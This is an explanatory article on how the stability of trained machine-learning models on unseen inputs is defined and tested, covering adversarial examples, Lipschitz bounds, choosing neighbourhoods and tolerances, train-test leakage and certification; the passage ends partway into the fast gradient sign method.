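# Stability of Trained Models on Unseen Inputs: What It Means and How It Is Tested

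## What it means for a trained model to be stable

A machine-learning model is stable when small changes to its input cause only small changes to its output. Stability matters because a model that analyzes X-rays or tracks a runway will be used on untested inputs, many of which closely resemble tested ones. If the model gives the right answer on one frame of a video, its users would like to conclude that it will also be right on the next frame. That conclusion requires stability, which a good test score does not establish.

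### The model as a function

A trained model is a function f. It takes an input x, such as an image or a row of sensor readings, and returns an output f(x). Training adjusts the function's internal numbers, its parameters, until the outputs match the correct answers on a collection of examples as closely as possible. When training ends the parameters stop changing, and what remains is one fixed function. (Some systems go on learning in operation. Each update then produces a new function, and evidence about the old one does not automatically carry over.)

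Developers usually divide their examples into three sets. They use the training data to set the model's parameters, and the validation data to make choices such as how large the model should be and when to stop training. They hold back the test data until the end, then use them to estimate how often the finished model errs. A model that does well on its training data but badly on its test data has fitted the quirks of its training examples, which is called overfitting.

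An unseen input is any input outside the training data. Almost every input a model receives in use is unseen because there are so many possible inputs. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 levels of brightness can take 256^784 forms, or about 10^1888. MNIST, a classic collection of handwritten digits at that size, has 60,000 training images. Most of the other possible images are visual static, but even a camera on a tripod, pointed at one digit, will hardly ever record the same 784 values twice. Adding training data makes the gaps between known inputs smaller but does not eliminate them.

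### Stability at a point

Defining a model's stability at a test point x requires a neighbourhood N(x) and, if the model outputs numbers, a tolerance ε. The neighbourhood is the set of all inputs that the allowed perturbations can produce from x. A perturbation is a specified small change, such as sensor noise, a one-pixel shift or a typing error. The tolerance is the largest change in output that the model's users will accept.

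A classifier, which returns a label from a fixed list, is stable at x when

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in N(x).

A model that outputs a number is stable at x when

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ ε for every x′ in N(x).

A single counterexample, meaning an input in the neighbourhood that breaks the condition, is enough to show that the model is not stable there. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines model stability in much the same way in its guidance on machine learning. A draft ISO/IEC standard (2025) instead uses "stability" only when the output must stay unchanged, and "sensitivity" when the output may change within a tolerance.

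The size of the neighbourhood has to come from something real outside the model, such as how much the sensor jitters or how far the camera moves between frames. Nearly all neural networks are continuous functions, so for any tolerance above zero, there is a neighbourhood small enough to keep the outputs within that tolerance. A tester who picks the neighbourhood after looking at the outputs can therefore pass almost any network that outputs numbers.

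Users care about near-duplicates, which are inputs that differ only in ways that should not change the answer, such as adjacent video frames. A simple numerical distance between inputs can fail to identify them. Shifting a detailed photograph by one pixel changes most of its pixel values, though the scene is the same. Adding "not" to "the valve is open" changes only a few characters but reverses the right answer to "can water flow?" A good neighbourhood contains only near-duplicates of its test point, and someone who knows the task has to judge whether it does.

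### The local Lipschitz constant

The definitions above give a yes or a no. A finer measure is the local Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change between any two inputs in a region:

L = max |f(a) − f(b)| / ‖a − b‖, over all pairs of different inputs a and b in the region.

Here ‖a − b‖ is the distance between the two inputs, and L is strictly the least upper bound of these ratios, since no single pair need attain it. If every input in a neighbourhood lies within r of the test point, the output can change by at most L × r, so the model is stable there whenever L × r is at most ε. A model can also be stable when L × r exceeds ε, because a harmless output change of 0.001 across an input gap of 0.00001 is enough to make L at least 100.

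A classifier's labels are discrete, so the Lipschitz constant applies to the numerical scores that determine them. Suppose the top score exceeds every other by at least 0.6, and no score has a local Lipschitz constant above 3. For each unit of distance the input moves, the top score can fall by at most 3 and another score can rise by at most 3, so the gap between them shrinks by at most 6. The label therefore cannot change if the input moves less than 0.1.

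A model can fit its training data perfectly and still be unstable on unseen inputs. For example, one model takes a single number as input, and its training data include the inputs 1.00 and 1.10, with correct outputs of 0.20 and 0.25. The trained model reproduces both outputs exactly, but at 1.05, which was not in the training data, it outputs 0.90.

| Pair of inputs | Change in input | Change in output | Ratio |
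|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 and 1.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 1.05 and 1.10 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 13 |
| 1.00 and 1.05 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 14 |

One extra evaluation shows that the function's local Lipschitz constant is at least 14, although the function looks nearly flat from the two training points alone. The constant may well be higher, because an untested pair of inputs could give a steeper slope. With a neighbourhood of 0.05 either side of 1.00 and a tolerance of 0.10, the input 1.05 is a counterexample to stability by a wide margin.

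We can detect this instability without knowing the correct output at 1.05. We only need to judge that a change of 0.05 in the input should not move the output by 0.70. That judgement would be mistaken, and the model correct, if the real quantity did spike at 1.05, for example because of a resonance.

An ordinary test set could easily have missed the spike. Suppose the spike is 0.02 wide and inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 10. A random test input lands in the spike with probability 0.002, so a test set of 500 inputs misses it about 37% of the time. A test set that did include inputs from the spike would probably show only one error, for an accuracy of 99.8%.

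### The discovery in image classifiers

Image classifiers turned out to have something like this invented spike. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues took networks that performed well on test images and used optimisation to find small changes that would most increase the prediction error. They could alter the prediction at will with changes too faint for a person to notice. They had expected such changes to leave the prediction alone, since a faint change cannot turn one object into another. They named the altered images adversarial examples, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) credits them with the first empirical observation of the phenomenon. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) illustrates it with a picture of a panda, which a network labels correctly at first but labels "wombat" after a little noise, invisible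 to a human, is added.

Researchers first attributed adversarial examples to overfitting and the nonlinearity of neural networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that they occur mainly because the networks behave too much like linear functions. For example, a score might be a weighted sum of 150,000 pixel values, with positive and negative weights of size 0.01. Changing every pixel by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, adds only 0.0001 per pixel but raises the score by 15 in total. If the directions are random, the contributions mostly cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.04. A model can therefore withstand random noise and still fail on a chosen perturbation of the same size.

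The linear account also offered a reason why adversarial examples carry over between networks with different designs and training data. Overfitting explains this less well, since one would expect each network to overfit in its own way. In the decade since, researchers have continued to debate the causes and published further attacks, defences and explanations.

### Accuracy and the constant model

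The classifiers in the 2013 work were accurate but unstable. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the model's output is correct, so measuring it requires knowing the correct answers. Testing stability means comparing the model's outputs with one another.

Accuracy and stability are most useful together. Suppose the correct label is the same throughout the neighbourhood of a test point, and a classifier is stable there. If the classifier labels the test point correctly, it is correct on every input in the neighbourhood, including untested ones. But if it labels the test point wrongly, it makes the same error throughout the neighbourhood.

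A model can be stable and still be useless. A runway-obstacle detector that outputs "clear" for every image has no counterexample in any neighbourhood, and because its scores never change, its local Lipschitz constant is zero everywhere. If one image in a thousand contains an obstacle, the detector is also 99.9% accurate, so someone who checked only stability and accuracy could approve it. The failure is obvious from the share of real obstacles it finds, which is zero.

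A useful classifier has to be unstable somewhere. If inputs can vary continuously and the model gives two of them different labels, the label must switch somewhere between them, so some almost identical inputs get different labels. Only a model that gives every input the same label is stable everywhere. A reasonable requirement is that the label switches where the correct answer changes or is open to dispute, and not within a group of near-duplicates.

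### Adverse conditions and repeated runs

Robustness is a broader term than stability. EASA uses it to mean maintaining the level of performance under all foreseeable conditions, and asks for separate checks of a trained model's stability and of its robustness in adverse conditions such as snow or fog. Fog changes the whole image, so it is not a small perturbation, and it may also change the correct output from "runway ahead" to "runway not visible". A model can be stable across foggy images and still give the same wrong answer to all of them. It can also perform well in fog on average while its output flips between consecutive frames.

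The boundary between the two is unclear. EASA lists sensor noise under stability and adversarial cases under adverse conditions, though the change that makes an input adversarial may be no larger than the noise. The mathematical definition does not separate them, because "every x′ in N(x)" includes the inputs that an attacker would choose.

Variation between runs is a separate matter. A system is deterministic if identical inputs always produce identical outputs. Strictly speaking, a trained model is a fixed function and therefore deterministic, but many systems add randomness. A chatbot typically draws each next word partly at random. Another technique, Monte Carlo dropout, switches off random parts of a network on each pass and uses the spread of the outputs as a sign of uncertainty. The ISO/IEC draft calls a model "less stable" when that spread is wide for a given input, though its formal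 definition of stability is different. The one-dimensional model above is deterministic because it returns 0.90 at 1.05 on every run, but it is still unstable.

If a system's answers differ in 3% of repeated runs on the same input, then a 3% difference between near-duplicate inputs is not evidence of instability. A tester has to measure the variation between runs first, or remove it by fixing the random choices.

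### Stability of the learning algorithm

Learning theory uses "stability" in its own sense, the one most likely to mislead a reader of the research literature. Sensitivity analysis studies how much a change in a system's input can change its output. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, applied this idea to the learning algorithm, whose input is a training set and whose output is a trained model. To test for stability in this sense, one removes a single example from the training set, retrains, and compares the two models.

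Their strongest notion is uniform stability. Write A_S for the model that algorithm A produces from training set S, and S∖i for the same set without its i-th example. Let z be any input together with its correct answer, and let the loss ℓ be a number that measures how bad the model's output on z is. The algorithm has uniform stability β if

|ℓ(A_S, z) − ℓ(A_S∖i, z)| ≤ β for every S, every i and every z.

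Bousquet and Elisseeff call an algorithm stable when β shrinks in proportion to 1/m. What this buys is a bound on the error on unseen inputs. If the loss always lies between 0 and M, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of the training set,

R ≤ R_emp + 2β + (4mβ + M) · √( ln(1/δ) / 2m ),

where R_emp is the average loss on the training data and R is the expected loss on new examples from the same source. When β is proportional to 1/m, the gap between the two shrinks roughly as 1/√m.

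This guarantee is valuable, but R is an average over inputs, and a narrow spike like the one at 1.05 adds almost nothing to it. So the bound can be tight even when the trained model is badly unstable at particular points.

A stable training algorithm can still produce a model that is unstable on some inputs. The k-nearest-neighbour method, for example, labels an input by majority vote among the k closest training examples. Bousquet and Elisseeff note that removing one of m training examples changes its answer on a new input with probability at most k/m. With k = 1 and 10,000 examples, that is at most one chance in 10,000, so the algorithm is very stable by this average measure. Yet if one training example has the wrong label, every input closest to it gets that label too, and a small change to an input at the edge of this region can change the answer.

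Conversely, an unstable algorithm can produce stable models. For example, an algorithm could count the "yes" labels in its training data and return a model that always outputs "yes" if the count is even and always "no" if it is odd. Every model it produces is perfectly stable because its output is the same for all inputs. But removing one "yes" example from the training data changes the model's output for every input.

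The counterpart of the constant model among learning algorithms is one that returns the same function whatever the data. Bousquet and Elisseeff point out that when the loss only records right or wrong, β can only be 0 or 1, and 0 means that the algorithm is of this kind. They get useful results by working with numerical outputs instead. For a family of methods that penalise complicated functions, they prove that a heavier penalty gives a smaller β. But a heavy enough penalty flattens the trained function towards zero, and the algorithm then learns nothing from its examples.

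### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data a model receives in use, either in the inputs or in their correct answers. For example, the inputs change when a runway detector trained on summer images is used in snow, and the correct answers for a fraud detector change when criminals adopt a pattern of payments that used to be innocent.

People responsible for safety-critical systems have reason to worry about both stability and shift. In their guidance, *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, Grese and Pasareanu warn that deep networks can produce unsafe predictions on "adversarial or unexpected inputs", and the two adjectives correspond fairly well to instability and shift. Instability can cause harm within seconds, even in familiar conditions. A camera running at 30 frames a second records 5,400 frames in a three-minute landing approach,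 nearly all of them almost identical to the frame before, and a model that errs on one frame in a thousand will make about five errors. Shift tends to develop more slowly, as seasons change, lenses wear and the operator adds new airports. A proof that the detector is stable around one summer image covers only inputs close to that image, and an image of the same runway under snow is well outside that range.

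## Setting the requirement and choosing the test inputs

Before testing a model for stability, its developers have to set the neighbourhood and the tolerance, and choose which inputs to test around. Bad choices can let an unstable model pass or make a stable one fail, however careful the testing is.

### The requirement as a formula

A stability requirement extends the definition of stability at one point to all the test points:

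d(f(x′), f(x)) ≤ ε for every test point x and every x′ in N(x).

Here d is the distance between two outputs. If the model estimates a length, d is the difference in metres. For a classifier, d is 0 when two labels match and 1 when they differ, and the tolerance ε is 0. (Many research papers use ε for the size of the neighbourhood. Here r is the size of the neighbourhood and ε is always the tolerance.)

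A hypothetical landing aid estimates the distance to the runway from a camera image. Its requirement might be that, for every test image taken in daylight between 300 m and 3,000 m from a paved runway, changing each pixel's brightness by up to 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 moves the estimate by at most 2 m. To set this requirement, the developers would have to choose the operating conditions, the perturbation, how to measure the difference between images, and the tolerance.

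### Operating conditions and perturbations

The operational design domain is the stated set of conditions under which a system should work. The draft ISO/IEC standard describes a domain as a set of attributes with limits, and gives the example of a speech recogniser built for German as spoken in Germany. Background talk and a poor microphone fall inside its domain, so the recogniser should work despite them. Users may also want to know how it performs on Austrian German, but a failure there does not violate the requirement because Austrian German is outside the domain.

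Besides listing the conditions a system must handle, a requirement sometimes needs to state how often each one occurs, because the system's overall results depend on those frequencies. If a speech recogniser does better on women's voices than on men's, a test with equal numbers of each will overstate its performance for a user base that is 80% male. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit scheme from the inspection company TÜV Austria that requires a statistical definition of the domain.

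Developers can find the relevant perturbations by starting from the domain. For a car, they can divide the driving conditions into weather, lighting and road surface, and work out how each affects the image. They can also start from failures in the field, which may reveal perturbations nobody had thought of. The ISO/IEC draft recommends starting from the domain when a project begins and adjusting the list during development.

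Developers need to decide how large each perturbation should be. For sensor noise, they can record a thousand frames of a fixed target and measure how much each pixel's value varies. To set a limit on rotation, they can measure how much the camera mount tilts in turbulence, and for lighting they can record the range of brightness over the hours of operation. Rewording has no natural scale, so testers usually write a list of alternative phrasings and ask people whether each one means the same as the original.

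Perturbations also occur together. A model may cope with a tilted image and with a noisy image but fail on one that is both. The ISO/IEC draft therefore calls for testing each perturbation separately where possible, and then testing meaningful combinations.

### Measuring the distance between inputs

The simplest neighbourhood contains every input within a distance r of the test point, so its contents depend on how distance is measured. One common measure for images is the largest change in any pixel, written L∞. Another is the Euclidean distance, written L2, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

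Suppose someone brightens all 784 pixels of a handwritten digit by 0.1. The maximum change to any pixel is 0.1, and the Euclidean distance is 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. If they instead turn eight pixels from black to white, the Euclidean distance is √8, again about 2.8, but the maximum change is 1, the largest possible. The first change leaves the digit as readable as before, while the second might close the top of a 4 and make it a 9 if the eight pixels are in the right place.

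The maximum change to any pixel is a suitable measure for sensor noise, which alters every pixel a little, but not for movement. When a black-and-white pattern shifts by one pixel, some pixels change from 0 to 1, and a neighbourhood wide enough to allow that contains every possible image. For shifts and rotations, developers do better to define the neighbourhood by the movement, for example as all the images produced by rotating x by up to 2°.

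Euclidean distance can treat a change of subject and a trace of noise as equal. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replace the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, which moves the image a distance of 19. Random noise of the same total size is imperceptible. They also prove that building a distance that always places inputs with the same correct answer closer together than inputs with different answers is as hard as solving the original task. Anyone who had such a distance could label new inputs without error by copying the label of the nearest labelled example.

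A third option is to measure distance in a learned representation. The tester runs both images through a trained network and compares the network's internal numbers. Two copies of a photograph that differ by a small shift are usually close together, which makes this measure good for finding near-duplicates. It is risky as a definition of the neighbourhood, because a network can compute almost the same numbers for images that look nothing alike. Using the internal numbers of the model under test would also be circular, since any change to the image that doesn't affect those numbers would count as no difference.

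### Deriving a tolerance

The tolerance should come from what the rest of the system can absorb. Suppose the controller that steers the aircraft can absorb an error of 5 m in the estimated distance to the runway, and the landing aid's error on clean images is never more than 3 m. Let x be a clean image, x′ a noisy version of it, and t the true distance. Then

|f(x′) − t| ≤ |f(x′) − f(x)| + |f(x) − t|.

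The second term on the right can be as large as 3 m, which leaves a tolerance of 2 m for the first. With noise of up to 0.02 per pixel, a local Lipschitz constant of 100 m per unit of brightness would be low enough to guarantee that the first term stays within this tolerance, since 100 × 0.02 = 2.

The calculation depends on 3 m being a maximum. If it is an average, the error on some images will be larger, and the total can exceed 5 m even though the model meets its stability requirement.

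The plain sum of the two errors is right here because the requirement covers every input in the neighbourhood, including any on which both errors are in the same direction. Engineers often combine independent random errors by adding their squares, which would leave √(5² − 3²) = 4 m for noise, but that rule works for typical errors, which partly cancel.

The tolerance also has to suit every use of the output. The estimates from two noisy versions of one image can each be within 2 m of the clean estimate and still differ by 4 m. If the controller also calculates the aircraft's speed by comparing frames a thirtieth of a second apart, a 4 m jump adds 120 m/s to the result. Such a controller needs a much smaller tolerance or a filter that smooths the estimates.

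Sometimes the correct answer changes between near-identical inputs. An aircraft approaching at 70 m/s covers 2.3 m between frames, so a test that requires estimates from adjacent frames to agree within the 2 m tolerance would fail a perfect model. Correcting for the distance travelled before comparing the outputs avoids this.

Developers should settle the tolerance, like the neighbourhood, before they see any results, as the ISO/IEC draft requires for its thresholds.

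### Neighbourhoods that are too wide

If a neighbourhood contains an input whose correct label differs from the test point's, a classifier can meet the stability requirement there only by mislabelling at least one of the two.

Tramèr and colleagues showed that this had happened with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Researchers had been building classifiers that were stable under increasingly large changes to each pixel, up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. To test whether changes of that size preserve the digit, the team matched each of 100 test images with a similar training image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts. They then made each test image more like its match, within the per-pixel limit. One team member also altered 50 images by hand. Forty people labelled the altered images, mixed with unaltered ones, and the team counted an image's digit as changed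 when at least 70% of its labellers agreed on a new label.

At a limit of 0.3, people saw a different digit in 21% of the automatically altered images. At 0.4 they did so in 37%, and for the images altered by hand the figure was 88%. The team then tested a classifier with a certificate, which is a proof that no counterexample exists in the neighbourhood. It was certified to give the original label for at least 87% of test images under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered images it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human labellers on only 63%. On the images altered by hand it agreed with them on 12%. The proof was correct, but the neighbourhood was wide enough to include images that people read as other digits, so the certified label was often wrong.

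One way to check the size of a neighbourhood is to measure the distance between the closest two examples with different labels. If that distance is at least 2r, neighbourhoods of radius r around differently labelled examples do not overlap. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured this distance in four image datasets, defining it as the largest difference in any pixel.

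| Training images | Radius that researchers usually test | Closest pair with different labels | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.11 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.09 |

The SVHN figure leaves out three faulty examples, including one image that appeared twice with different labels. The check is also useful for finding such errors.

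Yang and colleagues also proved that when the classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest class is both perfectly accurate and stable at radius r. An input moved by less than r from its own class is still less than r from that class and more than r from every other. So at the usual radii, a stability requirement need not reduce accuracy in principle, although the training methods they tried did not achieve this.

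A neighbourhood can pass the check and still be too wide. For MNIST, the check would allow any radius up to 0.37, yet people changed their answers on a fifth of the images that Tramèr and colleagues had altered by 0.3. A person or a program can make an image halfway between a 3 and a 5, even though MNIST contains none. The distance between the closest pair therefore gives only an upper limit on the radius, and the safe value may be much lower.

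Even the usual radius for CIFAR-10 may be too wide for some images. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested their best classifier using a standard set of automated attacks that changed each pixel by up to 8/255 (about 0.031). The classifier got 7,371 of the 10,000 attacked test images right. Three people and the AI model GPT-4 then labelled the other 2,629, and the team judged that 727 of these no longer fitted their original label. Some had become ambiguous, and others clearly showed a different object. Leaving out the 727 raises the classifier's score from 73.7% to 79.5%. The exact count is uncertain because the human labellers were all members of the research team, but it suggests that several per cent of the neighbourhoods in this heavily used benchmark contain images with a different correct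 answer.

The direct remedy is to have people label some of the perturbed inputs, especially the apparent counterexamples. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) does this in a test of medical advice from language models. The researchers reworded descriptions of patients and kept only the cases in which the majority verdict of a group of clinicians stayed the same. On those cases, more colourful language still lowered the accuracy of one model, Qwen, from 78.5% to 67.1% on one type of question. Because the clinicians' verdict had not changed, the drop is evidence of instability in the model rather than a change in the medical facts.

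### Models that ignore changes that matter

A model can also fail by giving the same output when the correct answer has changed, which researchers call excessive invariance. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* with a network that classified points in 100 dimensions as lying on the smaller or larger of two concentric spheres. The network reached 100% accuracy, yet they could move points from the inner sphere to the outer one along a direction that did not affect its output.

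Jacobsen and colleagues found the same fault in image classifiers by building a network that can run backwards. The network turns an image into a list of numbers from which it can reconstruct the image exactly. Classification uses only the first 1,000 numbers, one for each kind of object. The researchers combined the first 1,000 numbers from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network in reverse. The resulting picture looked like the second photograph but received exactly the same scores as the first. The network was about as accurate as ordinary ones of the time. A search also found such images for a standard network, ResNet-152.

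They attribute much of the problem to the usual training objective, which rewards a network for telling the training classes apart. If a few features are enough to do that, using others does little to improve the objective.

These pictures differ greatly from the originals, so a stability test, which stays close to each test point, would never include them. But making a model more stable can cause the same fault close to the test points. Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of MNIST classifiers to withstand larger and larger perturbations, and the classifiers agreed less and less with people on images whose digit had changed. On the altered images in which people saw a new digit at the 0.4 limit, an ordinary network agreed with them 51% of the time, compared with 8% for a network designed for stability.

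Excessive invariance also appears in models that combine vision and language. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested five of them on pictures of animals with an extra leg, such as a three-legged bird. They counted the legs correctly 2.12% of the time on average. The researchers concluded that the models were relying mostly on what they had memorised about animals. The same models might have looked very stable in a test that only checked whether their answer stayed the same under blur or noise.

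### Pairing stability tests with minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two inputs that differ in one small respect, and here testers choose a difference that should change the answer. *Invariant Features in Language Models* (2026) gives a text example that starts from the question "What is the official language of France?" The rewording "Which language holds official status in France?" should get the same answer. "What is the national currency of France?" keeps more of the original wording but needs a different answer. A model that passes both the rewording test and the minimal-pair test responds to the meaning, at least in these cases.

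*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) turns this idea into a score. A contrast set is a group of inputs close to a test point, each with its own correct answer, and the model passes only if it gets all of them right. A model that always gives the same answer fails any set that contains two different correct answers.

Reporting the two abilities separately is more informative. Lee (2025), in *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models*, did so for models that score how well a caption fits an image. Lee measured invariance error as the average of |s(I, c) − s(I, c′)| over reworded captions c′, where s(I, c) is the score of image I with the original caption c. To measure sensitivity, Lee changed one word in the caption, such as an object, colour or number, and counted how often the original scored higher than the altered version, which would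 happen 50% of the time by guessing.

CLIP ViT-L/14 had an invariance error of 0.009 and preferred the original caption 87% of the time. The large version of SigLIP had an error of 0.013 but preferred the original only 54% of the time. The two models look similar on invariance error alone. SigLIP does well on other image-and-text tasks, so its near-chance result may partly reflect how the test was set up, but the design is still worth copying.

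A third kind of comparison accounts for randomness in the model. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) tests three leading language models on difficult medical decisions. The researchers reworded the phrases that expressed a patient's values and, in separate versions, reversed their meaning. They also repeated the original text to see how often the decision varied by chance. Rewording changed the decision about as often as repetition did, so it gave no evidence of instability.

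For the landing aid, a minimal pair could be two images of the same runway taken from 500 m and 520 m. If each estimate is within 3 m of the truth, the second estimate should exceed the first by between 14 m and 26 m. A model that always outputs 500 m fails this test.

### How far test points lie from the training data

Test points should be unseen inputs from the operational design domain. An unseen input can be anything from a slightly cropped copy of a training image to a scene unlike any in the training data. A tester can measure the distance from each test point to its nearest training example and report the distribution of these distances.

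A very short distance to the training data suggests that a test point is a near-duplicate, while a very long one may indicate a rare condition or an input outside the domain. The tester can also group the test points by distance and compare the groups' failure rates. If the model fails more often at points further from its training data, the overall failure rate depends heavily on how many such points the test includes.

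Because pixel distance can miss near-duplicates, testers often measure this distance in a learned representation and then look at the closest pairs themselves.

### Near-duplicates shared between training and test sets

Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, used this method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of tiny photographs with 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images each. They trained a small network on the training images and used its internal numbers to find the training image nearest to each test image. One person inspected the pairs, starting with the closest, and stopped after 20 pairs in a row in which the two images were clearly different.

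In CIFAR-10, 286 test images had a duplicate in the training set, and in CIFAR-100, 891 did. Including duplicates within the test sets brings the totals to 3.3% and 10% of the test images. Most duplicates came from the same camera shot, with differences such as a colour shift or a change of scale.

The duplicates were much easier to classify. ResNet-110, a standard network, got 26.1% of all CIFAR-100 test images wrong, but only 2.9% of those with a duplicate in the training set. That implies an error rate of about 28% on the rest. On CIFAR-10, the error rate was 5.3% overall and zero on the duplicates. When Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with new images, the average error of six networks rose by 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 on CIFAR-100.

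The ranking of the networks hardly changed, which is reassuring for researchers who only want to know which method is better, but less helpful for someone who has to decide whether an error rate is low enough for a safety-critical system. The size of the effect also varies. *Training on test data* (2019) reports that one method's accuracy fell only from 84.4% to 84.0% after 5.98% of the test images were removed from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing.

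Duplicates are hard to eliminate completely. Barz and Denzler released cleaned versions of both test sets, but Whitton (2025), in *Watertight Data Splits*, found at least 192 more duplicates in the cleaned CIFAR-10 set and at least 32 in the cleaned CIFAR-100 set. None of the automatic similarity measures she compared identified every duplicate correctly. *Reducing Training Sample Memorization in GANs by Training with Memorization Rejection* (2022) suggests that Barz and Denzler missed some because they checked only the nearest training image. The makers of another test set, CIFAR-10.1, inspected the ten nearest.

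### Splitting by flight, patient or scene

Near-duplicates of training data often get into a test set because developers split their data at random. Suppose they have video from 100 landing approaches, with 5,400 frames each, and put a random 80% of the frames in the training set. The probability that the frames just before and after a test frame are both in the test set too is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. The other 96% of test frames have at least one adjacent frame in the training set and are nearly copies of it.

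This can distort a stability test as badly as an accuracy test. Suppose the model has a counterexample near 2% of the test frames that have a neighbour in the training set, and near 10% of those that do not. The random split would give a failure rate of about 2.3%, but the rate on a new flight, where no frame has a neighbour in the training set, would be 10%.

Developers can solve this by keeping related inputs together, for example by putting 80 whole flights in the training set and the other 20 in the test set. They should split medical scans by patient and photographs by scene. The right unit depends on what will be new when the model is used. If the landing aid has to work at airports outside its training data, developers should hold back whole airports for testing, because two flights to the same runway show much the same view.

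Splitting this way also shows how little independent evidence the test set contains. Its 20 flights have 108,000 frames, but results on frames from the same flight tend to be similar, so they provide much less evidence than 108,000 independent tests would.

TÜV Austria's scheme requires test samples that are independent of one another and come from the domain of use. Schweighofer and colleagues list leakage between data sets among the common problems that TÜV Austria's auditors have encountered. Checking nearest-neighbour distances is still worthwhile after a careful split, because it can reveal, for example, that one patient appears in the records under two numbers.

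### Certifying on data not used in training

Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, urge people who certify neural networks to use large and diverse sets of unseen data. They base this on an experiment with random seeds, which are numbers that fix the random choices made during training, such as the network's starting parameters.

One study trained ten small networks on MNIST that differed only in their random seeds, and another ten to detect frost in images of the surface of Mars. For each network, it used the first 100 images in the test set. It ran α,β-CROWN, a program that tries to prove that no change of up to r per pixel alters the label, for up to five minutes per image.

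The MNIST networks had an average accuracy of 99.5%, with a standard deviation of only 0.057 percentage points. The share of images the program certified at r = 0.007 varied much more between networks, averaging 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. For the Mars networks, the standard deviation was 0.198 points in accuracy and up to 11.8 points in the share of images certified. Networks with the same design and training data and nearly the same accuracy can therefore differ widely in how many images can be certified, so results for one network do not carry over to a retrained copy. Some of the variation may come from the program, because an image on which it runs out of time counts as uncertified even if no counterexample exists.

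Le and Cao also tested whether a network that does well on one set of test points does well on another. They split the 100 images in half and compared the networks' results on the two halves. For MNIST, the correlation between the halves was at least 0.97 at every perturbation size. For Mars, it ranged from 0.83 down to 0.31.

The low figure is weaker evidence than it looks because each half has only 50 images, so chance alone gives each percentage a standard error of up to about 7 points. The Mars networks differed by only about 6 points at that perturbation size, so sampling noise could hide a real, lasting difference between them. Using the same images for every network removes some of this noise, but probably not all.

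The study also does not show that certificates are more common around training inputs than around unseen ones, because all the images came from the test sets. Those images were not completely unseen either, because Le and Cao stopped training each network when its accuracy on the test set reached a chosen level. The test set therefore also served as a validation set.

Their results do show why it is risky to train several networks and keep the one with the most certificates, since part of its lead may be luck with those test points. With a correlation of 0.31 and a similar spread in both halves, a network that scores 10 points above average on the first half should score only about 3 points above average on the second. Developers who choose a network this way need a new set of test points to measure how stable it is.

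## Searching for failures and estimating how often they occur

A tester who has set the neighbourhood and the tolerance can ask whether the neighbourhood contains a counterexample, or how often a random perturbation would produce one. These questions need different methods, and their answers can differ greatly for the same model.

### Random sampling

The simplest test is to try perturbations at random and look at the outputs. This works well when the neighbourhood has few dimensions. For rotations of up to 2° either way, a tester can even try every hundredth of a degree, which takes only 401 images. But if every pixel can change separately, the neighbourhood has as many dimensions as the image has pixels, and random draws cover very little of it.

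A smaller version of the earlier linear example shows how much random tests can miss. The score is a weighted sum of 1,000 inputs, every weight is either 0.05 or −0.05, and the label changes if the score falls by 0.2. Moving each input up or down by 0.01 at random typically shifts the score by 0.0005 × √1,000, or about 0.016. Moving each input by 0.01 in whichever direction lowers the score reduces it by 0.0005 × 1,000 = 0.5, which is enough to change the label.

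The chance that a random draw lowers this score by 0.2 is less than one in 10^34, so no feasible number of draws would find a counterexample. Yet moving each input by 0.004 in the right direction changes the label.

Goodfellow and colleagues saw a similar effect when they tried to use random noise as a defence. Their handwritten-digit network misclassified 89.4% of deliberately perturbed images. Two networks trained on images with random noise of the same maximum size still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4%. Random noise has, on average, no effect along any particular direction, so the training images rarely included shifts in the harmful directions.

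### Following the gradient

A directed search uses the model's gradient, which lists how fast an output changes as each input value changes. Backpropagation, a standard algorithm, computes the whole gradient in one backward pass through the network. A tester without access to the network's internals has to estimate the gradient, for instance by changing each input value slightly in turn, which takes about 150,000 evaluations of the network for a typical photograph.

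The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step:

x′ = x + r · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(x, y)).

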